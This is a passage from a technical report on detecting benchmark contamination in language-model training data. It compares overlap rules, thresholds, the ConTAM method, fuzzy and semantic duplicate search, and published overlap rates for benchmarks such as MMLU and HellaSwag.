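overlap score = tokens in the longest match / L

The item made of three phrases now scores 8/24, or 33%. The rule also reduces the effect of phrases that many items share, such as "to make every square inch of the", an example Singh and colleagues give from a benchmark of school maths problems.

Xu and colleagues count characters, using the strings described above:

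overlap score = 50-character strings found in the corpus / all 50-character strings in the item

They call an item "dirty" if its score is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%, and "clean" if it is below 20%. They took the two thresholds from Meta's Llama 2 audit, and their reported overlap rates count only the dirty items. Singh and colleagues report that OpenAI also used 50-character strings for GPT-4 but picked only three at random from each item. With so few strings, two runs can give different results for an item when a page contains only part of it.

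Li found that exact matching produced both false matches and missed copies, and used METEOR instead, a score that Banerjee and Lavie designed in 2005 to compare machine translations with human ones. Li relies on its recall, the share of the query's words that also occur in a stretch of the web page, counting some changes of word form as matches. The stretch can be up to twice as long as the query, which leaves room for inserted phrases. A penalty lowers the score if the words are in a different order. With the exponent from the original version of METEOR, it works like this:

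overlap score = recall × (1 − γ × (c/m)³)

Here m is the number of matched words, c is the number of unbroken runs they form, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Li set γ to 0.8 and flagged items that scored above 0.75, though an appendix gives the threshold as 0.8. If a page contains every word of the query but no two are still next to each other in the right order, c equals m and the score is 0.2. But the penalty grows slowly, so a page could contain a 24-word query broken into 16 separate runs and still score 0.76.

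A more recent rule scores the question and answer separately. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe a small language model that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and other devices. They checked its pretraining data with 5-grams and gave rare 5-grams more weight than common ones, so that a run of technical terms counts for more than a stock phrase. Their formula is:

overlap score = 0.75 × stem overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

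An item counted as contaminated if its combined score for stem and answer overlap was at least 0.8, or if the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5. Borderline cases were settled with rules for each benchmark and inspection by hand. If a page copies the whole stem but none of the answer, the item scores 0.75 and is not counted unless somebody catches it as a borderline case.

### A copy with one changed word

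An invented item has this 24-word stem: "A student slowly heats a sealed glass flask of air over a small flame. Which property of the air stays the same during heating?" If a web page copies it but prints "quantity" instead of "property", the sixteenth word, the page shares a run of 15 words before the change and eight after it. The table applies each rule to the stem, treating every word as one token and, for the rule of Yang and colleagues, giving all 5-grams equal weight.

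| Rule | What matches | Overlap score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 3 of 12 13-grams | Not used | Yes |
| 70% of 8-grams (PaLM) | 9 of 17 8-grams | 53% | No |
| Tokens inside matches, n = 8, no mismatches | 23 of 24 words | 96% | Yes, at a threshold of 80% |
| Longest match, no mismatches | 15 of 24 words | 62.5% | Depends on the threshold |
| Longest match, one mismatch allowed | 24 of 24 words | 100% | Yes |
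| 50-character strings (infini-gram mini) | 6 of 16 strings | 37.5% | No, only "suspicious" |
| METEOR recall above 0.75 (Li) | 23 of 24 words, in two runs | 0.96 | Yes |
| Weighted stem and answer (Yang and colleagues) | 15 of 20 5-grams in the stem | 0.81 with the answer, 0.56 without | Only with the answer |

Any reader would call this page a copy, but it fails two of the rules, and the result of a third depends on whether the page includes the answer. The 50-character score is low because only 41 characters follow the changed word and its space, too few to hold a 50-character string. The eight words after the change therefore add nothing to the score.

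The position of the change also matters. If the page had changed the twelfth or thirteenth word instead, neither side of the change would have a run of 13 matching words, and the GPT-3 rule would miss the copy. The PaLM score would still be 53% and the token score 96%. The minimum match length can also change the result. With n = 10 and no mismatches allowed, the eight words after "property" no longer count, and the token score falls from 96% to 62.5%.

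If the page has an inserted word, as in "Which one property", it still contains all 24 words of the item, in runs of 15 and 9, so the token score with n = 8 is 100%. The longest match stops at the insertion even if the rule allows one mismatch, for the reason given above.

For short multiple-choice items, the token score is the loosest of the exact-match rules, and the PaLM rule is very strict. A benchmark can therefore have a low overlap rate under the PaLM rule even if most of its questions are online, because people retyped or edited them.

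### Where to set the threshold

When a rule produces a score, the auditor also has to choose a threshold. A high threshold misses edited copies, while a low one flags items that share only a common phrase with the corpus. Singh and colleagues found these false matches especially often in maths word problems, where a fragment such as "a mosaic with chips of" can match by chance.

The effect on the overlap rate depends on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues report how many items fell between their two thresholds in DCLM-baseline, so it is possible to work out what a lower threshold would have done:

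| Benchmark (1,000 items each) | Score of at least 80% | Score between 20% and 80% | Overlap rate if the threshold were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 277 | 142 | 41.9% |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 341 | 34.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 317 | 5 | 32.2% |

The choice hardly matters for ARC-Easy. Its stems tend to be short and yield few strings, so a page usually has all of them or none. For HellaSwag, the choice changes the measured overlap from zero to about a third of the benchmark. Many of the 341 items may be real but partial matches to the source text, or the matching strings may be common phrases, and the score can't distinguish between these cases.

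A given percentage also represents more matching text in a long item than in a short one. A match of eight tokens is 27% of a 30-token item but only 4% of a 200-token one. Under a single threshold, a shared phrase may be enough to flag the short item, while the long one must share whole sentences with the training data.

### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues use the model's scores to choose the rule and threshold, an approach they call the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). They argue that the choice can't be settled from the text alone. They reason that if an audit is meant to find items that give a model an unfair advantage, a good rule should flag items on which the model does better than on the rest.

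"Evaluation data contamination in LLMs: how do we measure it and (when) does it ..." compares four rules for scoring overlap: the share of n-grams that match, as used for PaLM; the share of tokens inside matches, which the paper traces to GPT-3; the share of tokens inside matches that may skip a limited number of tokens, as used for Llama 2; and the paper's own rule, based on the longest match. The comparison covers 13 benchmarks and seven models, of which four are first-generation Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and three are Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. The researchers had access to the training data of both families, so their matches show contamination in the strict sense, apart from false matches. Five of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and the commonsense reasoning tests COPA and SIQA. The others include trivia, maths and programming.

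For each combination of rule, benchmark and model, the method works as follows:

1. Compute an overlap score for every item.
2. Set a threshold and divide the items into a flagged and a clean subset.
3. Compute the estimated performance gain (EPG), which is how much higher the model's accuracy is on the whole benchmark than on the clean subset.
4. Repeat this for other thresholds and compare the results.

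Singh and colleagues plot the gain against the share of items flagged. If the curve rises as the threshold falls, the model does unusually well on the newly flagged items, and they count as true positives. If the curve falls instead, the rule has started to flag items that gave no advantage.

They also tried n-gram lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and skip budgets from zero to five. For the two rules based on n-gram and token shares, they tried requiring an n-gram to occur at least 1, 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus before it counted.

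The table below shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant gain under each rule at its best threshold. It covers the three multiple-choice benchmarks where any rule showed such a gain.

| Benchmark | Share of n-grams | Share of tokens | Share of tokens, extended matches | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

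Across all 13 benchmarks, 54 of the 91 pairs of model and benchmark showed a significant gain under the longest-match rule, compared with 33 to 37 under the other rules. But on HellaSwag and PIQA, the other rules usually did better when the threshold was above zero. This fits the earlier point about endings, because if a model gains from several short phrases in the right ending, a rule that counts only the longest one misses part of the effect. COPA and SIQA showed no significant gain under any rule, although some settings flagged up to about half of the items.

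These counts can exaggerate the difference between rules or models, because a result just short of significance counts the same as no effect. On the maths benchmark MATH, for example, the gain under longest match was significant for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model but not for the 13-billion one, though Singh and colleagues note that the two curves look very similar.

A minimum length of eight tokens worked best for almost every benchmark. With the n-gram rule on PIQA, 67.9% of items had a match at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the largest Llama model did unusually well on many of the items that were missed at n = 10. Requiring an n-gram to occur more than once also excluded items that showed a gain, so a minimum count of one was best. This is somewhat surprising, since text that appears only once in the training data should be harder to learn, but a question whose matching phrase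 appears once may also appear elsewhere in slightly different wording.

Eight was also the smallest value they tried, so the best value could be lower. Yang and colleagues use five, as do the example settings of the Allen Institute for AI's Decon. Shorter runs find more edited copies but also more chance matches, and the comparison doesn't show which length below eight best balances the two.

The skip budget raised individual overlap scores, by as much as 0.46 for one MMLU item, but hardly changed how the items ranked. The rank correlation between the scores with no mismatches and those with up to five was at least 0.978 for every benchmark and corpus, where 1 would mean an identical order. If an auditor can adjust the threshold, the order is what matters. With a fixed threshold of 80%, a skip budget can still decide whether an item is flagged, as it does for Meta's rule in the flask example.

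The best thresholds were far below the 70% and 80% in common use. For longest match on MMLU, they were 0.08 or 0.09 for the Llama models and between 0.09 and 0.12 for Pythia. A threshold of 0.08 flags any item shorter than 100 tokens that shares eight consecutive tokens with the training data, and therefore nearly every ordinary item with such a match. This makes it a sensitive way to find items worth examining, but a flagged item is not necessarily a copied question.

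### The risk of overstating the effect

An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports the one with the largest gain will tend to overstate the gain. Even if the matches had no effect on the model, its accuracy on the flagged and clean subsets would differ a little by chance, and the auditor would report the threshold where that difference happened to be largest. This risk is greatest when the clean subset is small, because the model's accuracy on it then varies more.

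Singh and colleagues recognise this problem. Instead of the largest gain, they look for the largest z-score, which compares the gain with the amount of noise to expect:

z = EPG / (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark, and N is the number of items in the clean subset. Suppose two thresholds both show a gain of 2 percentage points on a benchmark where σ is 0.5, but the first leaves 8,000 clean items and the second 2,000. The z-scores are about 3.6 and 1.8, so the method chooses the first threshold, which flags fewer items. The method guards against large gains that rest on a handful of clean items and leads to a more cautious overlap rate.

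The z-score is only a partial answer because it allows for the size of the clean subset but not for the number of thresholds and settings the auditor tried. In 20 independent tests with no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance level. Tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their items, so the true risk is lower, but not zero. Singh and colleagues concede that choosing the highest z-score from many rules and settings can produce results that aren't significant, so they also inspect the whole curve. A real effect should show up across a range of thresholds, not as a single peak.

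The formula also errs in the other direction, because σ/√N overstates the noise in the difference between the two accuracies. The clean subset is part of the benchmark, so the accuracies tend to move together. If a benchmark has M items and the flagged ones are a random selection, the expected noise is σ × √(1/N − 1/M). When an audit flags a tenth of the items, this is about a third of σ/√N, so the z-score is about a third of what it should be.

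Both errors matter most for borderline results. On MMLU, the average z-score for longest match was 7.3, which is too high to explain by a lucky choice of threshold. For the other rules, the average among models with a significant gain was between 2.3 and 2.6, so different thresholds could easily have changed which models those were. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half.

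A high z-score only rules out chance, and a rule can also look good because it selects easy items. Singh and colleagues raise this objection and reply that such a rule would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks. Their reply is reasonable, but item length would affect all the benchmarks. A match of a given length makes up a larger share of a short item, so all four rules tend to give short items higher scores. If short questions are also easier, the flagged items would show a gain even if the model had memorised nothing. Comparing flagged and clean items of similar length would help to test this.

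The method also can't detect exposure that didn't help the model, because it treats any match without a gain as a false positive. On three maths and programming benchmarks, the Pythia models showed no significant gain, although lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items. Singh and colleagues point out that these matches may be real and the models too small to benefit from them. An auditor who wants to know how much of a benchmark is in the training data therefore shouldn't use score gains to decide what counts as found.

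Many outside audits can't use the method because they search a public corpus without testing a model that trained on it. They could borrow a threshold from models with open training data. The best thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.02 between models on the same benchmark and 0.1 between benchmarks. A threshold for MMLU may therefore work for another model, but auditors shouldn't apply it to HellaSwag. If no suitable threshold exists, the auditor can publish every item's overlap score so that readers can calculate the rate at any threshold.

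## Checking for false matches and missed copies

Any matching rule will produce some false matches and miss some copies. An auditor can find the false matches by reading the search results. Finding missed copies takes more work because they don't appear in those results, so the auditor has to search again with a method that tolerates different wording.

### Reading and sorting the matches

For each match, the auditor retrieves a few hundred characters on either side and checks whether the page asks the same question, whether it gives the correct answer, and where the page came from. If there are too many matches to read, the auditor can check a random sample from each benchmark. If none of n sampled matches is false, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all the matches are false, or about 3% for a sample of 100.

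Xu and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort every item they had flagged across 24 benchmarks into four types. For each item, they took the 50-character string that was rarest in the corpus, retrieved one passage that contained it, with 400 characters on each side, and asked the model to choose a type.

| Type of match | Example | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl from January 2025 |
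|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, word for word | The MMLU question about credit periods, followed by "Ans: A" | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | An OpenBookQA question about a hawk | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without its answer | The ARC question about distances between galaxies, with options but no key | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False match | "Where do you buy vegetables?" on a page of unconnected sentences | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

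The hawk question asks which animal a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, with an eagle, a cow, a gecko and a deer as options. A research paper in the Pile used this question as a worked example, with the question and its answer combined into one statement ending in "swoop down on a gecko", next to the fact that hawks eat lizards.

These shares are approximate, and each column adds up to slightly less than 100%. The instructions to the model described the first type as a page with the question and the correct choice, but didn't say that the choice had to be marked as correct. A quiz page that lists every option without a key fits that description, so the model may have put some of these pages in the wrong row. The short passages could cause the opposite error, because an answer key at the bottom of a long page would fall outside the 400 characters, and the answer might also be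 on a different page. Xu and colleagues don't report how often a human reader agreed with the model.

The low share of false matches is also an average over many benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, 1% of the roughly 1,700 flagged items is about 17. Only ten of the flagged items came from CommonsenseQA, which has many short questions like the one about vegetables. A handful of false matches could therefore account for most of that benchmark's overlap rate but hardly affect the rate for MMLU, which had 277 flagged items. A person can read every match for the smaller benchmarks, and even the MMLU matches would take only a day or two.

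A human reader should compare the text of the options and ignore their letters. Xu and colleagues traced an MMLU item to a web page that listed its options in a different order, so the letter in the page's answer key could match a wrong option in the benchmark.

### How questions reach the web

Xu and colleagues also traced seven flagged items to their source pages and described four routes by which the overlap arose. The route affects whether the answer is likely to be on the page too.

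Some benchmark makers took their questions from the web, where the originals remain. AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, is on the site that publishes the exams, along with the answers. SWE-bench consists of real software bugs, and one was found, without its solution, on a site that records proposed code changes.

Some new datasets reuse questions from old benchmarks. GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, entered the 2025 crawl mainly through a dataset that tests whether models can spot mistakes. That dataset pairs GSM8K questions with wrong steps and wrong final answers, so a model that memorised these pages would do worse on the benchmark. GSM8K makes up roughly a tenth of flagged items in the crawl and almost none in DCLM-baseline, which partly explains why questions without answers are much more common in the crawl.

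Researchers and bloggers also quote single items as examples, as in the hawk paper. One item from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was in the edit history of an online repository, where someone had listed it as an example for prompts. The page didn't include the correct answer.

Finally, some items match questions that were already online. Xu and colleagues put an MMLU item in this group because it matched one on a website of multiple-choice questions in related fields. The website and the benchmark may both have taken the question from an older exam. Such pages often include an answer key, since people use them to study.

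*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from inside a model, lists a case that the four types leave out, in which the corpus contains the document an item was made from but no question or answer. A typical example is the WikiHow article behind a HellaSwag item. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MIXTUREVITAE*, call this "source overlap" and distinguish it from a leak of the test itself. Their training corpus matched two programming benchmarks, and they point out that public code naturally includes solutions to common exercises. An audit should count such matches separately, because they expose the model to the source material but not to the test.

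### Stock phrases, exam instructions and short stems

Exam writers reuse phrases, which can cause false matches. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, counted the sentence "Express your answer as a common fraction" 1,225 times in DCLM-baseline and 6,519 times in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model. If each word is one token, the sentence has eight tokens including its full stop. A rule with a minimum match of eight tokens would therefore find a match in either corpus for any maths problem that ends with this sentence. Standard instructions at the top of an exam paper cause the same problem when a benchmark includes them in its items.

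One remedy is to ignore n-grams that are very common in the corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a decontamination procedure that skips any n-gram that occurs more than 10,000 times. When the researchers inspected the n-grams by hand, they found that these changed from benchmark content to common phrases at about 300 occurrences, but they set the limit much higher to be safe. The higher limit suits decontamination because deleting a few stock phrases does little harm, while leaving a test question in the data could spoil the evaluation. An audit that aims for an accurate count should use a lower limit. The sentence about fractions would still count as a match in DCLM-baseline with a limit of 10,000, but not with a limit of 300.

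The right limit grows with the size of the corpus, so 300 won't suit every audit. A low limit can also remove real copies, because people may have reposted a popular exam question hundreds of times. Reading the n-grams just above the limit will show whether any belong to a particular question.

Another remedy uses the benchmark's own training questions. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers are free to use, and a test split for evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues listed the 13-grams in the test questions and removed those that also occurred in the training split. This excludes phrases that recur throughout the benchmark, and it prevents the permitted use of training questions from being mistaken for a leak of the test questions.

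Subtraction fails if the two splits share actual problems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic questions in an evaluation shared a 13-gram with the training data. Both sets came from the same pool of problems, which the team had assumed was reserved for evaluation. Subtracting the 13-grams common to both sets would have removed this overlap from the count.

Nguyen and colleagues also used a list of text patterns to filter out boilerplate and exam instructions, and removed common words such as "the" and "of" before forming the 13-grams. A single stock phrase was rarely enough to flag a document, because they required it to contain at least three different 13-grams from the test questions, and these had to make up at least 0.1% of all the different 13-grams in the document.

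These filters can miss copies of short questions. Removing common words reduces the 13-word question about the mineral to about four words ("property", "mineral", "determined" and "looking"), too few to form a 13-gram. If a page copies only one question, that question needs at least 15 remaining words in a row to produce three matches. Copies in long documents are even harder to detect, because a question with 20 remaining words yields eight 13-grams, which is less than 0.1% of the total in any document with more than 8,000. Short question stems may partly explain why the scan flagged only 17 documents for ARC in a corpus of 346 million.

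None of this helps much with short, ordinary stems such as the one about vegetables. For these, the auditor has to check whether any of the answer options appears near the matching text.

For longer questions, the auditor can search for a string from the middle to avoid stock openings and endings. Anand did this for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, searching the OLMo 2 corpus and finding 15-word strings from 183 of 346 problems (53%). With 25-word strings, which Anand considers very unlikely to match by chance, the search found 77 of the 219 problems that were long enough (35%). Some of the difference may be due to chance matches, and some to copies with an edit somewhere in the longer string. The auditor can only tell these apart by reading the matches.

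### Copies with small edits

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine for finding edited copies that allows for substituted, inserted and deleted words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. It then compares phrases word by word.

A search for "olympics gold medal" works as follows:

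1. The program lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
2. It extends each of them with words similar to "gold", looks up the resulting phrases in a suffix array, and discards those that never occur.
3. It repeats this for "medal" and returns the phrases that remain.

Discarding phrases early keeps the search manageable, because most combinations of similar words never occur in real text. The program scores the remaining phrases with this formula:

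similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − c) − 1))

Here c is the cosine similarity of each pair of words, which is 1 for identical words, and β is 10,000. The phrase's score is close to the similarity of its least similar pair. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word pairs score 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrase scores 0.62. Each inserted or deleted word multiplies the score by a factor below 1, which is close to 1 for words that carry little information, such as "the".

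Yoneda and colleagues used soft search to check 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu. They took every run of ten tokens in each question and counted a run as found if the corpus contained a phrase with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. They flagged a question if they found at least 80% of its runs. Exact search flagged 338 questions, and soft search flagged 36 more. They read all 36 and confirmed 29, of which 18 were reworded copies and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

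One of the reworded copies shows that a single missing word can hide a match from an exact search. An MMLU stem begins "The difference between dc and ac in electric circuits" and breaks off after "in dc, charges flow". A page in FineWeb-Edu has the same sentence without the "in" before "electric circuits", and completes it with the correct answer, "in one direction". Every run of ten tokens in the short stem includes that "in", so the exact score is zero even though the page gives both the question and the answer.

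Of the 36 questions, 27 came from the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Yoneda and colleagues judged 18 of these to be reworded copies, four to have changed numbers and five to be false matches.

A benchmark item and a web page can contain different numbers but have the same answer. An MMLU item describes two games and asks whether to flip a fair coin 30 or 300 times in each. One game requires more than 80% heads. A web page has the same question with 60% in place of 80%. Fewer flips give a better chance of passing either threshold, so a model that memorised the page would get the item right. In other cases, the change does affect the answer. An ARC item asks for the numbers of protons, electrons and neutrons in an atom of tin, and the matching page asks about xenon. Memorising the numbers for xenon would lead to a wrong answer, though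 the page teaches the method.

A stricter reader would probably uphold fewer than 29, judging by the matching passages that Yoneda and colleagues print. They accepted a page asking which form of energy cannot travel through a vacuum as a match for an ARC question asking which form can. Word vectors are prone to this mistake because people use opposites in similar contexts. For an MMLU question about a law on Native American graves, the printed passage mentions the law but contains no question about it.

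Even with all 29, the share of flagged questions rises only from 13.2% to 14.3%. The program can find only copies that follow the original nearly word for word, so this small rise doesn't show that reworded copies are rare. It can't match "U.S." with "United States", for example, or recognise a rearranged sentence. It also needs 21.6 TB to index FineWeb-Edu, about three times the size of the text, while an FM-index would take up less than half the size of the text.

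### Rewording and translation

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes models trained on rephrased benchmark questions, including ones from MMLU. According to *Excess Separability*, the rephrased questions escaped n-gram searches but still raised scores. Searching for shared wording therefore can't find every harmful copy, even if the auditor has the entire training corpus.

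Translation is an extreme form of rewording. A question and its translation may share only names and numbers, so an audit in one language reveals little about copies in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* could also run the 13-gram search in English, because its training data included the English originals of its translated questions. The paper acknowledges that this still misses paraphrases, and that it didn't test for them.

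When an auditor doesn't have the originals, comparing meaning is more promising than translating the benchmark and searching for exact matches. Two translators will rarely choose the same words, so an exact search would miss most copies.

### Searching by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. They counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so harder problems that contain the test item as a special case also count.

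They used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector so that passages with similar meaning have similar vectors. They embedded all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 GB in total, which took two days on eight H100 GPUs. For each benchmark item, they looked for the training texts with the most similar vectors.

Two texts with similar vectors can be about the same topic without posing the same problem. Among the top candidates, almost none of those at the lower similarities were real duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those at similarities above 0.8. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge up to 100 candidates per item from each of five datasets. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs Flash had accepted.

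Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Many MBPP exercises are standard tasks, such as flattening a nested list, so it isn't surprising that other people had written the same exercises.

Standard decontamination filters would have removed very few of the duplicates:

| Filter | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
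|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Full procedure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The figures are low partly because these filters look for shared wording, and most semantic duplicates have little wording in common with the original. Still, the table shows that a developer can apply every common filter and leave about nine in ten of the CodeForces duplicates in the data.

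The 76% rate for CodeForces is less certain because it depends on how many candidates are checked for each problem. Only 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match. The judges' errors also affect the rate. In a hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs, the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs where the test item was a special case of the training problem, and accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. However, an item is counted if the judges accept any of its candidates, so false acceptances can add up. With 500 candidates, even one false acceptance per thousand would give an item without any duplicates a 39% chance of being counted. The second judge should catch many of these errors, but the sample is too small to show that the remaining rate is negligible. The MBPP rate is more reliable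 because about 40% of its sampled candidates were duplicates.

The programming results don't carry over to multiple-choice benchmarks. The only multiple-choice benchmark in the study was MuSR, which asks the reader to solve a murder mystery by choosing between two suspects. The closest training texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates when they read them. This is good evidence that the post-training data contains no duplicates, since they searched all of it, but weaker evidence for the pretraining data, where a single copy had only a 1% chance of being in the sample. MuSR's stories are long and invented, so other people are unlikely to have written the same puzzle by chance. Exam questions in MMLU or ARC cover standard material and could well have more duplicates, but the study didn't search for copies of those questions.

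### Leakage or learning material

Whether a semantic duplicate should count against a benchmark score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues treat it as leakage because they think a reasoning test should measure how a model handles new problems, and that a model trained on the same problem in different words only needs to recognise it. In their fine-tuning experiments, training on duplicates mostly raised scores on the same benchmark and not on related ones.

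One objection is that practice problems are a normal way to learn. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a version of it in which developers should try to cover every common task in training. If the resulting model is useful, how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks may not matter. They accept this as a reasonable goal, but reply that developers should then say openly that they have given up the separation between training and test data. They also doubt that a model that covers the gaps between known problems will always work as well as one that can handle new ones.

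Some developers already choose training data for its resemblance to benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions, after removing n-gram matches with the test questions. Models trained on the top pages matched the average accuracy of models trained on DCLM-baseline across ten benchmarks, using about half the computing power. Most of these pages were probably related to the questions rather than copies of them, since even the highest-ranked pages were only moderately similar to any question. Pages chosen for 39 other benchmarks also improved results on the original ten, which suggests that the models had learned something general. But choosing pages for the original ten reduced the models' broader abilities.

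The broad definition of a duplicate covers too much when applied to multiple-choice questions about facts. A geology textbook that explains luster teaches everything a model needs to answer the question about the mineral. If that counted as leakage, almost any fair question about established knowledge would be contaminated, and only a model with no training data on the subject could get a clean score. The broad definition suits MuSR better, because its facts are invented and no textbook contains them. A training text that leads to the same solution would defeat the purpose of the test.

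An audit of MMLU or ARC should therefore count a text only if it poses the same question, even in different words, and not if it merely teaches the answer. For reasoning benchmarks such as MuSR, the broader definition is reasonable. In either case, reporting separate figures for verbatim copies, reworded copies and copies with changed numbers helps readers who use a different definition calculate their own rate.

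## Overlap rates found in common benchmarks

Published overlap rates range from 0.4% to 45% for MMLU and from zero to 85% for HellaSwag. Auditors searched different text from different years and used different rules for what counts as a copy, so a rate means little unless the corpus, rule and date are given with it.

### Rates by benchmark

In the table below, the figures for DCLM-baseline and the June 2025 crawl come from the Infini-gram mini website's bulletin, which covers 24 benchmarks. The figures for web pages come from Li's 2023 search.

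| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | DCLM-baseline | Crawl CC-2025-26 | Web pages found with Bing and listed in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Date of the text* | | The decade to 2022 | June 2025 | October 2020 to October 2023 |
| *Rule* | | At least 80% of the question's 50-character strings, exactly as written | The same | METEOR score above 0.75 for the question with its correct answer |
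| C-Eval | Chinese exams | Not checked | Not checked | 45.8% |
| MMLU | Exams | 28.4% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mostly MMLU, made harder | 16.2% | 6.9% | Not checked |
| ARC-Challenge | School science tests | 34.1% | 4.8% | 28.7% |
| ARC-Easy | School science tests | 31.7% | 6.2% | Not checked |
| AGIEval | Admission and professional exams | 3.1% | 4.6% | Not checked |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 15.6% | 12.2% | Not checked |
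| GPQA | Subject experts | 0% | 2.7% | Not checked |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Social IQa | Crowdworkers | 0.5% | 0.1% | Not checked |
| HellaSwag | WikiHow articles and video captions | 0% | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| WinoGrande | Written from scratch | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

The two audits also used different questions. Xu and colleagues checked test questions, with a sample of 1,000 for the larger benchmarks. Li checked every question in each set, but used validation questions for all benchmarks except MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The DCLM-baseline rates in the paper by Xu and colleagues, such as 27.7% for MMLU, differ slightly from those in their bulletin, but by less than the sampling error.

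For MMLU, the rates for DCLM-baseline and Li's web pages are almost the same, although the audits don't show whether they flagged the same questions. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) got a similar result when they searched OLMo 2's training data for the full text of MMLU questions and found exact copies of 24%. OLMo 2 trained partly on DCLM text, so this result isn't independent of the DCLM-baseline figure. Even so, it is fairly safe to conclude that about a quarter of MMLU was on the web in close to its original wording by 2023.

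Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched Google for up to 1,000 test questions from each of 12 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether any result contained an exact or nearly exact copy. They flagged 45% of the sampled MMLU questions and 24% of those from MMLU-Pro. A search engine covers pages that no single crawl captured, as well as pages that appeared after a given model's training, so the 45% figure probably overstates how much of MMLU an older model trained on.

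### Exam questions and hand-written questions

Exam questions have the highest overlap rates in Li's audit, and several findings suggest that copies spread through educational websites. Balepur and colleagues had people search for questions by hand, and many turned up on flashcard and tutoring sites. Godey and colleagues found an educational website with a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, along with answers and explanations. Its pages are in the DCLM data.

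The first release of MMLU came with a list of web pages that developers should leave out of their training data. Li found that these pages accounted for only 1.5% of the flagged MMLU items. Excluding the entire websites that host them would still have covered only 21% of the flagged items.

The bulletin reports a 13.2% overlap rate between MMLU and the Pile, which contains text up to 2020, the year MMLU came out. People had little time to repost the benchmark, so most of these matches are probably exam questions that were online before MMLU was released.

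In Li's search, 24.3% of MMLU items turned up with their answer and 4.8% without it. For C-Eval, the figures were 40.6% and 5.1%.

Hand-written questions mostly have low rates, as the table shows for WinoGrande, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations. OpenBookQA is an exception, with rates of 15.6% in DCLM-baseline and 10.8% in the Pile even though crowdworkers wrote its questions. AGIEval is an exception in the other direction, since its questions come from exams such as the SAT but its rate in DCLM-baseline is only 3.1%. The largest exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its makers wrote the questions themselves, but Balepur and colleagues found 47% of them online, slightly more than for MMLU.

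A benchmark's age doesn't explain these exceptions. Balepur and colleagues point out that HellaSwag is older than TruthfulQA but had a rate of zero in their audit.

### Filtered corpora and raw crawls

DCLM-baseline contains three times as much of MMLU as an unfiltered crawl, even though it is a filtered corpus and filtering can only remove pages. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher because DCLM-baseline is larger and draws on a decade of crawls, while each raw crawl covers only a few weeks.

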